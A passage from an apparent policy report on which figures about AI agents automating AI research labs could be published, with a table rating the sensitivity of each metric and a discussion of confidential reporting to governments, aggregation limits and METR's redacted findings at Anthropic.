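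Confidentiality also makes METR's work harder to check. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer people who could notice a mistake.

### What could be public

McCandlish's worry about helping competitors applies to some figures much more than to others. Chan and colleagues rate how sensitive each of their metrics is:

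| Figure | Sensitivity | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of productivity | Low | Little, because the answers are subjective |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | Low to moderate | Which companies are behind |
| Researchers' use of time | Low to moderate | What AI automates, and research priorities |
| Computing power's share of research spending | Moderate | The broad structure of the budget |
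| Faults in AI-made work | Moderate to high | Weak oversight |
| Division of computing power | High | Resources and research productivity |
| AI's role in major decisions | High | Strategy and how the company makes decisions |

The figures that companies can safely publish are often the least informative. Staff surveys are safe to publish, for example, but data on how a company divides its computing power would be much better evidence of whether agents are driving progress.

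Companies could publish some of the useful figures without revealing much sensitive information. Chan and colleagues consider headcount fairly sensitive, but note that outsiders can already find some of this information on sites such as LinkedIn. A company could also publish the growth in its spending on agents relative to its other research spending, without revealing how many chips it has. The results of a randomized trial would show how much a model helped without revealing how the company built it.

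For more sensitive figures, Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reports to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. But a total can hide the most important changes. If four developers used agents equally and one doubled its use while the others didn't change, the total would rise by only 25%. And if only two companies reported, each could work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

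Companies could also wait a year before publishing how they divided their chips. Competitors would learn less from figures that old, and outsiders could still check whether a company's claims at the time were fair. But that would be too late for anyone deciding whether to intervene, so governments or auditors would need the current figures in confidence.

The public would then have to trust whoever saw them. In its November report, which uncutnews.ch reproduces in German, METR warned that the redactions forced the public to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine METR's reasons for thinking progress could accelerate further.

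Governments would also need people who can interpret the data. Fist and colleagues think policymakers are poorly equipped to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. They recommend a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates AI models.
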